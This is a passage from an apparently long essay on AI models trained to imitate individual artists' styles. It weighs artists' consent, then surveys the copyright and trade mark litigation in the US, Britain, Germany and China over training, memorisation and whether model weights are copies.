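The first is a diffusion model's ordinary training error, here for Furer's paintings. In the second, *x′<sub>t</sub>* is a noisy version of a picture that the original model made from a more general prompt, *c′*. The second error grows if training makes the model lose its earlier way of drawing. Egger removed it, in effect setting *λ* to 0, because it pulled the output back towards Stable Diffusion's usual look. He also raised the maximum number of training steps from 800 to 10,000. At one picture per step, 10,000 steps would use each painting in a set of 131 about 76 times.

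After this training, the models could no longer follow prompts. Egger and Furer consider this an advantage because nobody's words influenced the pictures. But long training on a small set of images makes copying more likely, and they do not report checking for copies. Copying Furer's own paintings would not have wronged him, but it would have undermined the idea that the model had made something new.

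Each model generated 100 pictures, or 1,000 in all, and Egger and Furer together chose five, one per period. Furer printed them on A4 paper, pencilled the proportions onto canvases a metre square and painted them in acrylic. He copied the models' mistakes too, including illegible handwriting and a date that reads "7.9.8 81". Then he painted replicas of five of his old works to hang beside them, so that the age of the canvas would not reveal which was which. The pairs went on show at the university in March 2024. For the third pair, Furer deliberately chose a particularly bad generated picture and a good one of his own, so the pairs are not a fair comparison between his work and the models'.

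In the third picture, the model had drawn into the 10-centimetre white border that Furer usually leaves, which he took as proof that it did not understand his work. When he and Egger checked the training set, they found that he had sometimes drawn into the border himself, which suggests that an artist's style can be less consistent than his description of it.

The models also filled backgrounds that Furer would have left calm. Egger thought this was an error, but Furer liked it and began painting wild backgrounds himself. Egger and Furer say they found no earlier project in which an artist painted the output of a model of his own work. Salle was doing something similar in the same years, although he paints over his model's pictures rather than copying them.

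### A portrait machine and a shared voice

The artist Tobias Gutmann travelled the world as a "portrait machine" called Face-o-mat, drawing thousands of people in an abstract style. With David Simon of the studio Lucid, he then used those portraits to teach a computer to draw like him. In *Face-o-mat Apprentice*, Gutmann and Simon write that they are recreating the artist himself, and ask whether a machine's failures can be as poetic as a person's. They do not discuss who owns the model, who earns from it or what would happen if Gutmann changed his mind. These questions may not matter much unless the two collaborators fall out. The people in the portraits also have a stake, although an abstract drawing reveals less about a sitter than a photograph would.

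In July 2021 the musician Holly Herndon released Holly+, a model of her singing voice, through a website where anyone could upload a recording and download a version in her voice. She expected people to imitate singers' voices with or without their consent, and preferred to set the rules for hers. She gave a DAO (a group whose members vote on decisions and record them on a blockchain) the power to approve official works for sale. The announced terms gave 50% of the profit from an approved work to its maker, 40% to the DAO and 10% to Herndon.

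Holly+ imitates Holly Herndon's voice, so it is closer to a digital replica than a model of a painter's brushwork is. But it is the only one of the four projects that strangers, such as fans, had permission to use without an engineer or a contract.

| | Salle's model | Furer's models | Face-o-mat Apprentice | Holly+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the model | Salle, in some accounts; it runs in Davis's Wand | Egger trained and ran them | Not stated | Herndon and her partners |
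| Who may use it | Salle, working with Davis | Egger and Furer; others may use the released code and one decade of paintings | Visitors sit for it; nothing stated about other uses | Anyone, through the website |
| Who chooses the output | Salle | Egger and Furer together | Not stated | The user; the group approves official sales |
| Who is paid | Salle and his galleries; possibly Betaworks | No payment reported | Not stated | The user, the group and Herndon |
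| Can permission be withdrawn? | Not stated | Not stated; hard for the released paintings | Not stated | The website can close, but finished recordings remain |

### How much the artist's permission settles

There is a simple argument that consent fully settles the ethical question. Mengert was wronged because a stranger used her work and her name without asking. People can permit things that would otherwise wrong them, as a patient does with a surgeon. If Salle and Furer agreed to how their work was used, nobody took anything from them, and an outsider who objects is defending people who have no complaint.

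This seems right for Salle and Furer themselves, but their models also depend on other people's work. Egger rejected ArtBench's 60,000 pictures because their copyright was unclear, but then started from Stable Diffusion, whose makers had trained it on far more pictures with no clearer rights. *Reproduction of Artist's Unique Visual Style* (Vēliņa, 2026) describes art students in Riga who also started from Stable Diffusion, each training LoRAs on 30 to 100 of their own pictures.

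A defender can reply that the base model supplies only general skill, much as museums do for a young painter, and that the style comes from the artist who agreed. The photograph-trained model in *Opt-In Art* partly supports this, since it shows that Furer's models could have been built without other artists' pictures, though they were not. Few alternatives existed in December 2022, when Egger sent Furer the first results, but an artist starting now has less excuse for using a base model trained on other artists' work.

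Salle's case is more awkward because he chose some of the other artists himself. Hopper died in 1967 and de Chirico in 1978, so much of their work is probably still in copyright. Salle had Lerner's permission for a few lines of verse, but the accounts of the training don't mention permission for the paintings. He could say that he used only a handful, to teach formal ideas that nobody owns, and that painters have always learned this way. That is a decent defence of what the model took from Hopper, but training still involves copying the pictures. *Painting in the Present Tense* (2026), Thaddaeus Ropac's leaflet for Salle's Venice exhibition that year, describes the model as trained "primarily" on Salle's own work. Salle thinks he didn't need the other artists' work, so he could presumably have left it out.

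What people do with a model can also go beyond what the artist first agreed to. Furer's project began with still pictures. Egger tried to animate the paintings with video models in 2023 and failed. By summer 2025 newer models could do it, and eight students made the animations. Furer is a co-author of the paper that presents them, so he evidently had no objection. He and Egger have also released the paintings from 1981 to 1990 for artistic, research and educational use. Anyone can now make a model of Furer's style from that decade, and he will not choose the pictures.

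Consent is usually handled with a contract that specifies what each party may do and requires a new request for anything else. Herndon's rules come close to this. Such a contract works best for people who can foresee the uses and have the standing to insist on terms, and Salle admits in *How to Train an Artistic AI* that he has "scant understanding" of the technology. If Davis builds what he learned from Salle into a product for other painters, Salle's agreement to a model for his own studio might not cover it, though it could if the two discussed it at the start.

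Posthumous use is the hardest later use to plan for. Small points out that Salle's model could keep producing pictures after he dies. In *Preservation vs. Fabrication*, Zhang argues that posthumous AI work requires the artist's explicit prior consent, but that consent is not sufficient. Zhang also requires permanent labelling, and holds that AI may carry out an artist's intentions but never invent new ones. By this standard, even signed permission from Salle would not justify making new "Salles" after his death.

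Zhang's last condition is too strict if an artist wants the machine to continue, because the new pictures are then what he intended. But his use of a model while alive is not enough to show that he wants this. Asked whether AI might replace him, Salle shrugged and told Small, "that's the future". But he told Delgado that he had no interest in pushing a button and letting the machine make the painting, and after his death there would be nobody to do the part he cared about.

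Finally, an artist may regret agreeing. Removing a picture from a folder does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The reliable remedy is to delete the model or retrain it without the picture, but even that fails if other people have copies, as it would have for Mengert once Kalu's model was public. Using a LoRA can make withdrawal easier, because its owner can delete the add-on and keep the base model. Keeping the model out of users' hands can also help, as with the Holly+ website, where users sent in a recording and got one back without receiving the model.

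Artists often make irrevocable decisions. Salle can't take a canvas back from a collector because he no longer likes it, and nobody thinks this makes the sale invalid. But the collector has only one painting, while someone with a copy of Salle's model could make another 500 pictures to choose from.

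## Andersen v. Stability AI and the US courts

On 13 January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the painter Kelly McKernan and the illustrator Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in federal court in San Francisco. Unlike Salle and Furer, who could agree terms with the people who built their models, these three artists had not been asked for consent. Two months before the lawsuit, DeviantArt, a website where artists have posted their work since 2000, had launched a generator that ran on Stable Diffusion.

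In their *Class Action Complaint*, Andersen, McKernan and Ortiz (2023) accused the companies of copyright infringement, stripping artists' details from pictures, misusing artists' names and unfair competition. They brought the case on behalf of all artists in their position. They defined a picture "in the style of" an artist as one that "others would accept as a work created by that artist", which excludes broad categories such as fantasy or impressionism. They wrote that people were already selling such pictures online and taking commissions away from the artists. The complaint is therefore largely about the use of general models as virtual twins, although none of the three companies had built a model of a single artist.

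### What a model contains

The artists call Stable Diffusion a "complex collage tool". They say that training stores a compressed copy of every picture in the model, and that the program mixes these copies to answer a prompt. The companies reply that nobody could fit five billion pictures into a working program, and that training captures concepts using equations. In its *Defendant's Answer to Complaint* (2025), filed in a different suit, Midjourney describes training as extracting "statistical information" from pictures.

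Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, helped the artists by saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. If the images numbered five billion, the file has room for

$$\frac{2\times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{5\times 10^{9}\ \text{pictures}} = 0.4\ \text{bytes per picture}$$

The average of 0.4 bytes per picture is about three bits, enough to distinguish roughly nine possibilities. No compression method could fit a Sarah Andersen comic into that, so Mostaque's claim can't be true of every picture. But a model may store a few pictures in detail and almost nothing of the rest. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered some training pictures almost exactly, though few of them were art.

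The same arithmetic helps the maker of a virtual twin much less. If someone trains a 20-megabyte add-on file on 20 illustrations, the file has one megabyte for each picture, which is more than the size of many JPEGs. The maker could not argue that the file had no room for copies, although having room doesn't prove that it contains any.

### Why the artists rely on training

Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the case on 30 October 2023, but let the artists amend nearly all of the dismissed claims (*Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2023). The only surviving claim was that Stability AI had infringed Andersen's copyrights by copying her pictures to train Stable Diffusion.

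McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their pictures with the Copyright Office, and their lawyer told the judge they were not making copyright claims. Andersen could sue only over 16 collections she had registered. She did not have to specify which of those pictures the company had used. A search for her name on Have I Been Trained, a website for searching training data, had turned up her work, and Orrick thought it plausible that a dataset of five billion pictures included everything she had registered and put online.

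The artists had also argued that every picture Stable Diffusion makes is an unlawful derivative work (an adaptation of someone else's work) because the program derives it from copies. If they had won on this, any imitation from the program would have infringed, and they would not have needed a right to style. Orrick found it implausible that every training picture was under copyright. He also doubted that the claim could succeed unless a generated picture was substantially similar to a protected one. The artists had made that similarity harder to show by conceding in the complaint that a generated picture was unlikely to closely match any particular training picture.

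Because of the idea–expression distinction, a picture that shares only an artist's style does not infringe. Training involves a separate act of copying. LAION's dataset lists only the web addresses of pictures, so a developer has to download each picture before training on it. The download copies the whole picture, including everything that copyright protects. An artist who sues over this copy doesn't have to show that any generated picture looks like her work, but she does have to overcome the defence of fair use.

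Claims about output alone continue to fail. In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a freelance artist's suit against the publisher Hachette, which he accused of using AI to make covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his artwork. The artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his art, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. Stability AI and DeviantArt evidently hope for a similar result against EVOX, which is suing them over about 104,000 car photographs. They argue that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). That argument may defeat a claim about output, but it does not cover the training, which they defend by arguing that it was fair use and that EVOX sued too late.

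The artists also tried early on to protect their styles through the right of publicity. They first claimed that the companies had exploited their "artistic identities", then narrowed this to a claim that the companies had used their names in advertising. Orrick dismissed this too, because the complaint did not describe any advertisement or promotion that used one of the three names. He added that, as far as the claims concerned style, the companies had made a strong case for preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state laws granting equivalent rights. Copyright law may therefore prevent an artist from using state publicity law to protect her style, even though it doesn't protect that style itself.

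### The model as a copy

The artists filed a new complaint in November 2023, joined by seven more artists, including Greg Rutkowski. They added a fourth defendant, Runway, which had helped to train Stable Diffusion, and dropped the publicity claims. In August 2024, Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2024).

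Two of these claims go beyond training. The artists argue that the finished model is an infringing copy of their pictures, and that giving people the model is equivalent to distributing the pictures. Both arguments depend on whether Stable Diffusion contains protected parts of their work. Orrick did not think it mattered, at this stage, that the model would hold those parts in a different medium, as numbers.

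Orrick was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed that the facts in the complaint were true and asked only whether they would make a plausible case. He did not decide what, if anything, the model contains. The artists had cited Mostaque's remark, research on memorisation, and pictures that the companies' products made when prompted with their names. DeviantArt pointed out that Carlini and colleagues, whose paper the artists had cited, had found very few near-copies, even among the most duplicated pictures. Orrick refused to weigh the research at that stage. DeviantArt's argument is a good one, though, and the artists will probably need evidence about their own pictures to answer it.

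DeviantArt also argued that it had not trained any model, and that if using Stable Diffusion made it liable, the millions of other people who had downloaded the software would be liable too. Orrick let the claim against DeviantArt proceed. A ruling that Stable Diffusion is an infringing copy would affect hobbyists, because a LoRA doesn't work without the base model. Under such a ruling, even a painter who fine-tuned the model only on her own pictures would have copies of other artists' work on her computer.

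The new complaint also accuses Stability AI and Runway of inducing users to infringe. Stability AI's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2024) objects that the artists had not tried to show that it encouraged infringement. Orrick thought it plausible, on the facts alleged, that the company had designed the product to make infringement easy. The companies may challenge the claim again, because in March 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for infringement by their customers. Midjourney has relied on that ruling in a suit by three film studios. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

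| Claim | October 2023 | August 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying pictures to train a model | Survived against Stability AI; dismissed against Midjourney | Survived against Stability AI, Runway and Midjourney | Undecided |
| The model as an infringing copy | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Survived | Undecided |
| Inducing users to infringe | Not yet in the case | Survived against Stability AI and Runway | Undecided |
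| Removing authors' details from pictures | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Dismissed for good, because no output was identical to an artist's work | Decided against the artists, subject to appeal |
| Right of publicity | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Already dropped by the artists | No longer in the case |
| Breach of contract by DeviantArt | Dismissed, with permission to amend | Dismissed for good, because its terms of service did not forbid using Stable Diffusion | Decided against the artists, subject to appeal |
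| Unjust enrichment | Not yet in the case | Dismissed as preempted, with one last chance to amend | No longer in the case |
| False endorsement and trade dress | Not yet in the case | Survived against Midjourney | Undecided |

The artists also tried to protect their styles through a claim of unjust enrichment. They argued in their briefs that the companies were profiting from the ability to mimic them. Orrick replied that their complaint was instead based on the use of their works, which is a matter for copyright.

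### Midjourney's list of artists

The surviving claims most closely related to style come under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute, and concern only Midjourney. The company's chief executive, David Holz, posted a spreadsheet of about 4,700 artists' names on the chat service Discord, calling it "our style list". The list included Andersen, Rutkowski, Ortiz, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye. These five artists also complain that Midjourney's public "showcase" displayed users' pictures with the artists' names.

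These claims matter especially to Rutkowski because he was not among the six plaintiffs whom the 2023 complaint identified as having registered works in LAION's largest dataset. He was in the case chiefly because of his name, which people had typed hundreds of thousands of times.

To prove false endorsement, the artists must show that they have a protectable interest in their names and that Midjourney's use of them was likely to mislead buyers into thinking the artists sponsored or approved the product. Midjourney answers that it said nothing false, since the list described styles its generator could recognise. According to Holz, the names came from Wikipedia and the card game Magic: The Gathering. The company also invokes the First Amendment, under which an expressive work may often use a name if the name is artistically relevant and does not explicitly mislead people about the source. Orrick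 thought it unclear whether promoting a commercial image generator counts as that kind of expression.

The list seems like weak evidence of endorsement, since few people would believe 4,700 artists had all approved a product. The showcase looks stronger, because a visitor who sees one picture beside one artist's name on the company's own site has more reason to think the artist was involved. But if the name appeared as part of a prompt, regular Midjourney users would probably understand it as an instruction. A survey of buyers would be much more useful than either side's guess.

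The five artists also claim trade dress, the protection for a product's look, in their art, so they have to define that look. In their complaint, they describe Rutkowski's as "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style" and Kaye's as three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen of fixed width, each showing a small moment in her life. Kaye's description might be specific enough to identify her work, but Rutkowski's would fit many fantasy book covers.

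Midjourney argues that the descriptions are too broad and would give the artists a monopoly on ordinary features of art. It also argues that these features are functional, meaning that they do a useful job that competitors must be free to copy. Orrick accepted that some of the descriptions were vague on their own, but he considered them together with the sample pictures, the names and the way the generator works. The artists still have several things to prove:

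- The look must be distinctive, or buyers must have come to associate it with one artist. Surveys, sales, advertising and deliberate copying can all count as evidence.
- The look as a whole must not be functional.
- Midjourney's output must be likely to confuse buyers about its source.
- Midjourney must share control over the imitations, because its users write the prompts. The artists say that it does, since it built the system and promoted artists' names as prompts.

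The artists call CLIP, the network that connects words with pictures, a "trade dress database" from which Midjourney can retrieve each artist's look. CLIP is not literally a database, because it has no entry for Rutkowski that anyone could look up. But when Stability AI replaced CLIP in Stable Diffusion 2, typing his name stopped producing his style, so the artists can fairly say that much of the connection between his name and his look was in CLIP.

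Midjourney also cited a leading treatise, according to which courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trade mark protection for an artist's style. Orrick acknowledged this in the 2024 order but thought the older cases did not readily fit a product that responds to artists' names and a company that advertises those names. He deferred the question until he had a full record.

In June 2025 the court held that the content of Midjourney's training data was irrelevant to false endorsement, and that a trade dress comparison needs only the generated pictures, according to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Midjourney could therefore win the dispute over training and still lose the false endorsement claim over its use of artists' names. Someone who builds a virtual twin without using the artist's name could defeat a false endorsement claim but still lose over training.

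### The timetable

The artists filed a second amended complaint in October 2024. NYU JIPEL, a law journal, reported that the trial would begin on 8 September 2026, but no trial began that day. The case has moved more slowly than later suits against AI companies, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) noted in February 2026, when the artists obtained a delay of about three months.

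They obtained another delay on 28 September 2026, over Stability AI's opposition. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the first expert reports are now due on 8 December 2026. At a hearing on 29 September 2027, Orrick will consider whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of the claims on the evidence without a trial (summary judgment). He has not set a trial date, and he wrote that he did not expect to grant further delays.

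As of early December 2026, Orrick has not ruled on fair use or decided whether training Stable Diffusion infringed anyone's copyright, whether the model contains any of the ten artists' pictures, or whether Midjourney misled anyone. Delay works against illustrators who say they are losing commissions, although their side asked for both of this year's extensions.

### Fair use and *Bartz v. Anthropic*

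Courts weigh four factors when considering fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character. Most rulings on AI training so far concern text.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the same court as Orrick, ruled that the training was fair use. Midjourney has quoted his description of training as "spectacularly" transformative. He also accepted Anthropic's buying and scanning of printed books. But he ruled that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not fair use, whatever the company later did with them. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, so no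 appeals court reviewed the ruling. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, points out that this result depended on the evidence before him and was not a general approval of training.

Alsup's reasoning about training could carry over to pictures fairly easily. If a model can lawfully learn from a novel to write something else, companies will argue that it can also learn from a painting to draw something else. But his ruling does not bind Orrick, and the authors in his case had not complained that Claude gave users copies of their books. The artists in *Andersen* say that image generators can reproduce training pictures and that the companies promote their ability to imitate particular artists. Orrick could accept everything Alsup said about learning and still find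 that this output counts against fair use.

The part of the ruling about pirated books is harder to apply. Most of the pictures in LAION's datasets were on public websites, often because the artists had posted them there for people to see. The developers neither bought copies, as Anthropic did with the printed books it scanned, nor took them from a pirate library. They could argue that anyone who opens a web page downloads its pictures. The artists could answer that displaying a picture doesn't give a company permission to keep it and build a product from it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief in the litigation against OpenAI that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. That argument would help an artist much more if a developer had taken her pictures from a pirated art book than from her own portfolio page.

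The brief also relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a Supreme Court case that did involve pictures. Warhol had based a silkscreen of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the foundation later licensed the silkscreen to a magazine. The court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith despite Warhol's very recognisable style, because both pictures served much the same purpose of illustrating a magazine story about Prince.

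Artists can argue by analogy that an illustration from Midjourney on a book cover serves the same purpose as one from Karla Ortiz. The companies reply that the relevant copy is the one they made for training, which nobody looks at, and that its purpose is to extract patterns. So the first fair use factor may depend on whether a judge considers the purpose of that copy or of the product the company built with it.

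### The first appellate ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether AI training is fair use, and it ruled against the AI company. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, a rival legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points in a court's decision. The court held that they were protected by copyright and that Ross had infringed it. It treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

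Lawyers disagree about the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes the copyright owners' case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. It is a real concern for a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but it would seldom matter for pictures, because there are countless ways to paint a subject such as a dragon.

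The ruling does not bind courts in California. Ross's tool was also not generative; it answered questions by finding existing court decisions, so the case did not concern large numbers of new works. The ruling should still encourage the artists for two reasons. Ross lost over what it had copied for training, although its tool did not show users the headnotes. Ross had also used Westlaw's material to compete with Westlaw, and the artists say that image generators likewise use their work to compete with them.

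This reasoning seems to threaten the maker of a virtual twin more than it threatens Stability AI. A company that trains a general model can say that it copied Andersen's comics, along with five billion other pictures, to learn how words relate to images. Someone who fine-tunes a model on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, as Kalu did, wants her style, and people can then use the model instead of commissioning her. But Kalu gave his model away, and non-commercial use usually counts in favour of fair use. No American court appears to have ruled on a model trained to imitate a single artist, and *Andersen* may not produce such a ruling, because all four defendants are being sued over general models.

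## Courts in Britain, Germany and China on the model itself

Judge Orrick has not yet decided whether Stable Diffusion contains any of the *Andersen* artists' pictures. In November 2025, a week apart, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on whether a model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) are a copy of the works used to train it. If they are, everyone who shares the file is distributing copies, including a hobbyist who uploads a LoRA. Otherwise, an artist has to sue over some other act.

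### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to businesses, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that it had scraped millions of Getty's pictures to train Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had abandoned most of its copyright case. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explains why in her High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about generated pictures because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. A claim about database rights depended on the other two, so Getty dropped it too.

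Smith later dismissed the abandoned claims, but she wanted her order to record that Getty had given them up, so that nobody could suggest a court had decided them. The case therefore leaves open whether it is lawful to train an image model in Britain on other people's pictures.

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned importing the model into Britain. British law forbids importing or commercially distributing an article that is an "infringing copy" if the importer or distributor has reason to know that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to train the model. It did not claim that the weights still contained any of the photographs.

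Stability replied that only a physical object can be an article, but Smith disagreed. The 1988 Copyright Act treats storing a work "in any medium by electronic means" as copying, and she saw no reason to exclude cloud storage merely because it had not been invented when the Act was passed. This part of the ruling helps artists, since a model can still be covered by the law when people download it instead of buying it on a disk.

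Getty lost because the article also has to be a copy. Both sides relied on a 2004 ruling that a memory chip was an infringing copy for as long as it held copied data, which was a fraction of a second. Smith concluded that an article must contain a copy at some point, however briefly, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never contained one. The photographs were stored elsewhere while training adjusted the weights, which were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

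Getty's lawyer warned that companies could do their copying abroad and bring the resulting models into Britain. Smith answered that Parliament can't have meant the Act to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. Her answer assumes the point in dispute, although the wording of the Act seems to support her.

Smith's ruling depends on what Getty tried to prove. The technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights do not directly store billions of pictures, but also that the model can memorise individual pictures and reproduce them almost exactly. Smith recorded that there was no evidence of this for any of Getty's photographs, but she did not find that image models never contain copies.

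Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim. Its website puts a watermark on every picture, and Stable Diffusion sometimes produced versions of the watermark in new pictures. Smith found that some of these infringed the Getty Images and iStock trade marks, based on three example pictures from early versions of the model. There was no evidence that anyone in Britain had produced a watermark with the later versions, and Smith called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". An illustrator whose signature appears in generated pictures could cite this part of the ruling only if the signature were a registered trade mark. Otherwise, the illustrator would have to claim passing off, which Smith declined to rule on.

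In case a higher court disagrees with her about copies, Smith also considered who would be responsible for sharing the model. She found that people in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that each download counted as an import. Stability would be liable for the versions it had put on Hugging Face, but not for the first versions, which university researchers had released on their own pages. It also would not be liable for its online service, DreamStudio, because users received only pictures from servers abroad and never the model.

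On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she thought "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on this point and that no court had considered it before. She refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

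A win for Getty would probably cover only downloadable models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability could then avoid the ruling by offering the same model as an online service from abroad. The firm also thinks the Court of Appeal might reach Smith's result for a different reason, particularly if it considers the parliamentary debates on the Act. Stability had wanted to use those debates to argue that an "article" must be a physical object. If the Court of Appeal accepted that argument, artists would be worse off than under Smith's ruling, because the import rules would not apply even to a downloaded model containing memorised pictures.

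### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine German lyricists. ChatGPT gave users the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour, granting an injunction, damages and a right to information, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court held that the lyrics were contained in the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that storing them there was a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the reproduction in each answer.

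OpenAI's models hold weights rather than readable lyrics, and a program uses the weights to calculate the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) explains that the court thought this made no difference, because the lyrics were fixed in the weights in a way that let people extract them. The court also ruled out coincidence, and Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the correct tokens were often close to 100% for the memorised passages.

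An invented example shows why such high probabilities matter. Suppose that a verse is 100 tokens long and that the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. The chance of getting the whole verse right is then

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

At a probability of 0.5 per token, which would still be a confident guess in ordinary writing, the chance falls to

$$0.5^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

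A model that merely knew what German pop songs are generally like would never produce the verse.

OpenAI relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The headnotes to the official text of the judgment, LG München I (2025), state that the exception covers copies made while assembling the training data but not those made in training the model. The court reasoned that memorised lyrics no longer serve any analysis and remain in the model. It also held OpenAI, not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for the answers. A user who provokes an output can take over that responsibility, but a simple request for a song's lyrics is not enough.

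The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, which was that ChatGPT had violated the original authors' personality rights by crediting altered lyrics to them. Greg Rutkowski has faced a similar problem with misattribution.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" too far by including text that a model memorises incidentally, and that it undermines the purpose of the mining exception. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

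The same regional court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American music generator, over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, the court found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, by memorising them in the model, by offering the model to the public, and through the songs it generated. The judges had to apply American law to the training there, and they wrote about 30 pages on fair use. They found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

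*GEMA v. Suno* is closer to an illustrator's situation than the lyrics case is, because a recording, like a picture, can be recognisably the same without matching exactly. It also treats offering the model as a separate infringement. Under Smith's reading of British law, an online service run from abroad would not be liable under the import rules even if its model contained many copies.

### How far the two rulings conflict

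The Freelance writes that the Munich court directly contradicted Smith. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the evidence in the two cases. GEMA could show the judges that ChatGPT reproduced its authors' lyrics. Getty accepted that its photographs were not in Stable Diffusion, and argued that this didn't matter. If GEMA had taken the same evidence to London, it could have passed Smith's test by arguing that the model had contained a copy. Getty's theory would probably have failed in Munich too, because the judges there relied on being able to recover the works.

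The courts seem to disagree about when a model contains a copy. Smith contrasts a model that stores works with one that has learned patterns from them. The Munich judges treat a pattern as a stored work if it is precise enough to reproduce that work. In the Suno case they compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, both of which discard some of the original. This is a good comparison for a memorised song, because a JPEG is also just numbers from which a program has to rebuild the picture.

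The comparison with a JPEG works less well for most of what is in an image model. A JPEG reproduces its picture every time someone opens it, whereas researchers needed an enormous search to extract about a hundred training pictures from Stable Diffusion. A court that followed the Munich court would have to check an artist's pictures one by one, and might find that the model contained only a few of them.

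The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this for Germany. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) mentions a case there, C-250/25, about Google's chatbot Gemini and news articles. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers, but his view does not bind the judges. A ruling limited to Gemini's answers would leave open whether the model is a copy, and British courts would not have to follow any ruling from the EU court.

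### Ultraman and Medusa

Chinese courts have ruled on cases closer to the everyday use of virtual twins, involving LoRAs that users made and shared. A Shanghai company with rights in Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television, sued the operator of a Hangzhou platform where people could train and publish models. Barceló describes how a user uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and trained a LoRA. The LoRA's cover and sample pictures were substantially similar to the character. Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI-generated content and copyright infringement in China* reports that other users could download the models on the platform, share them or train them further.

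Because the platform had not made the LoRA, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered how much it was to blame for what its users did. In September 2024 the court held it liable for contributory infringement, meaning that it had helped others infringe the right to make a work available online. The platform displayed generated pictures in sections called "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. The company had asked for 300,000 yuan and got 30,000, about $4,200, and the court rejected its claim of unfair competition. The company appealed, according to Hogan Lovells.

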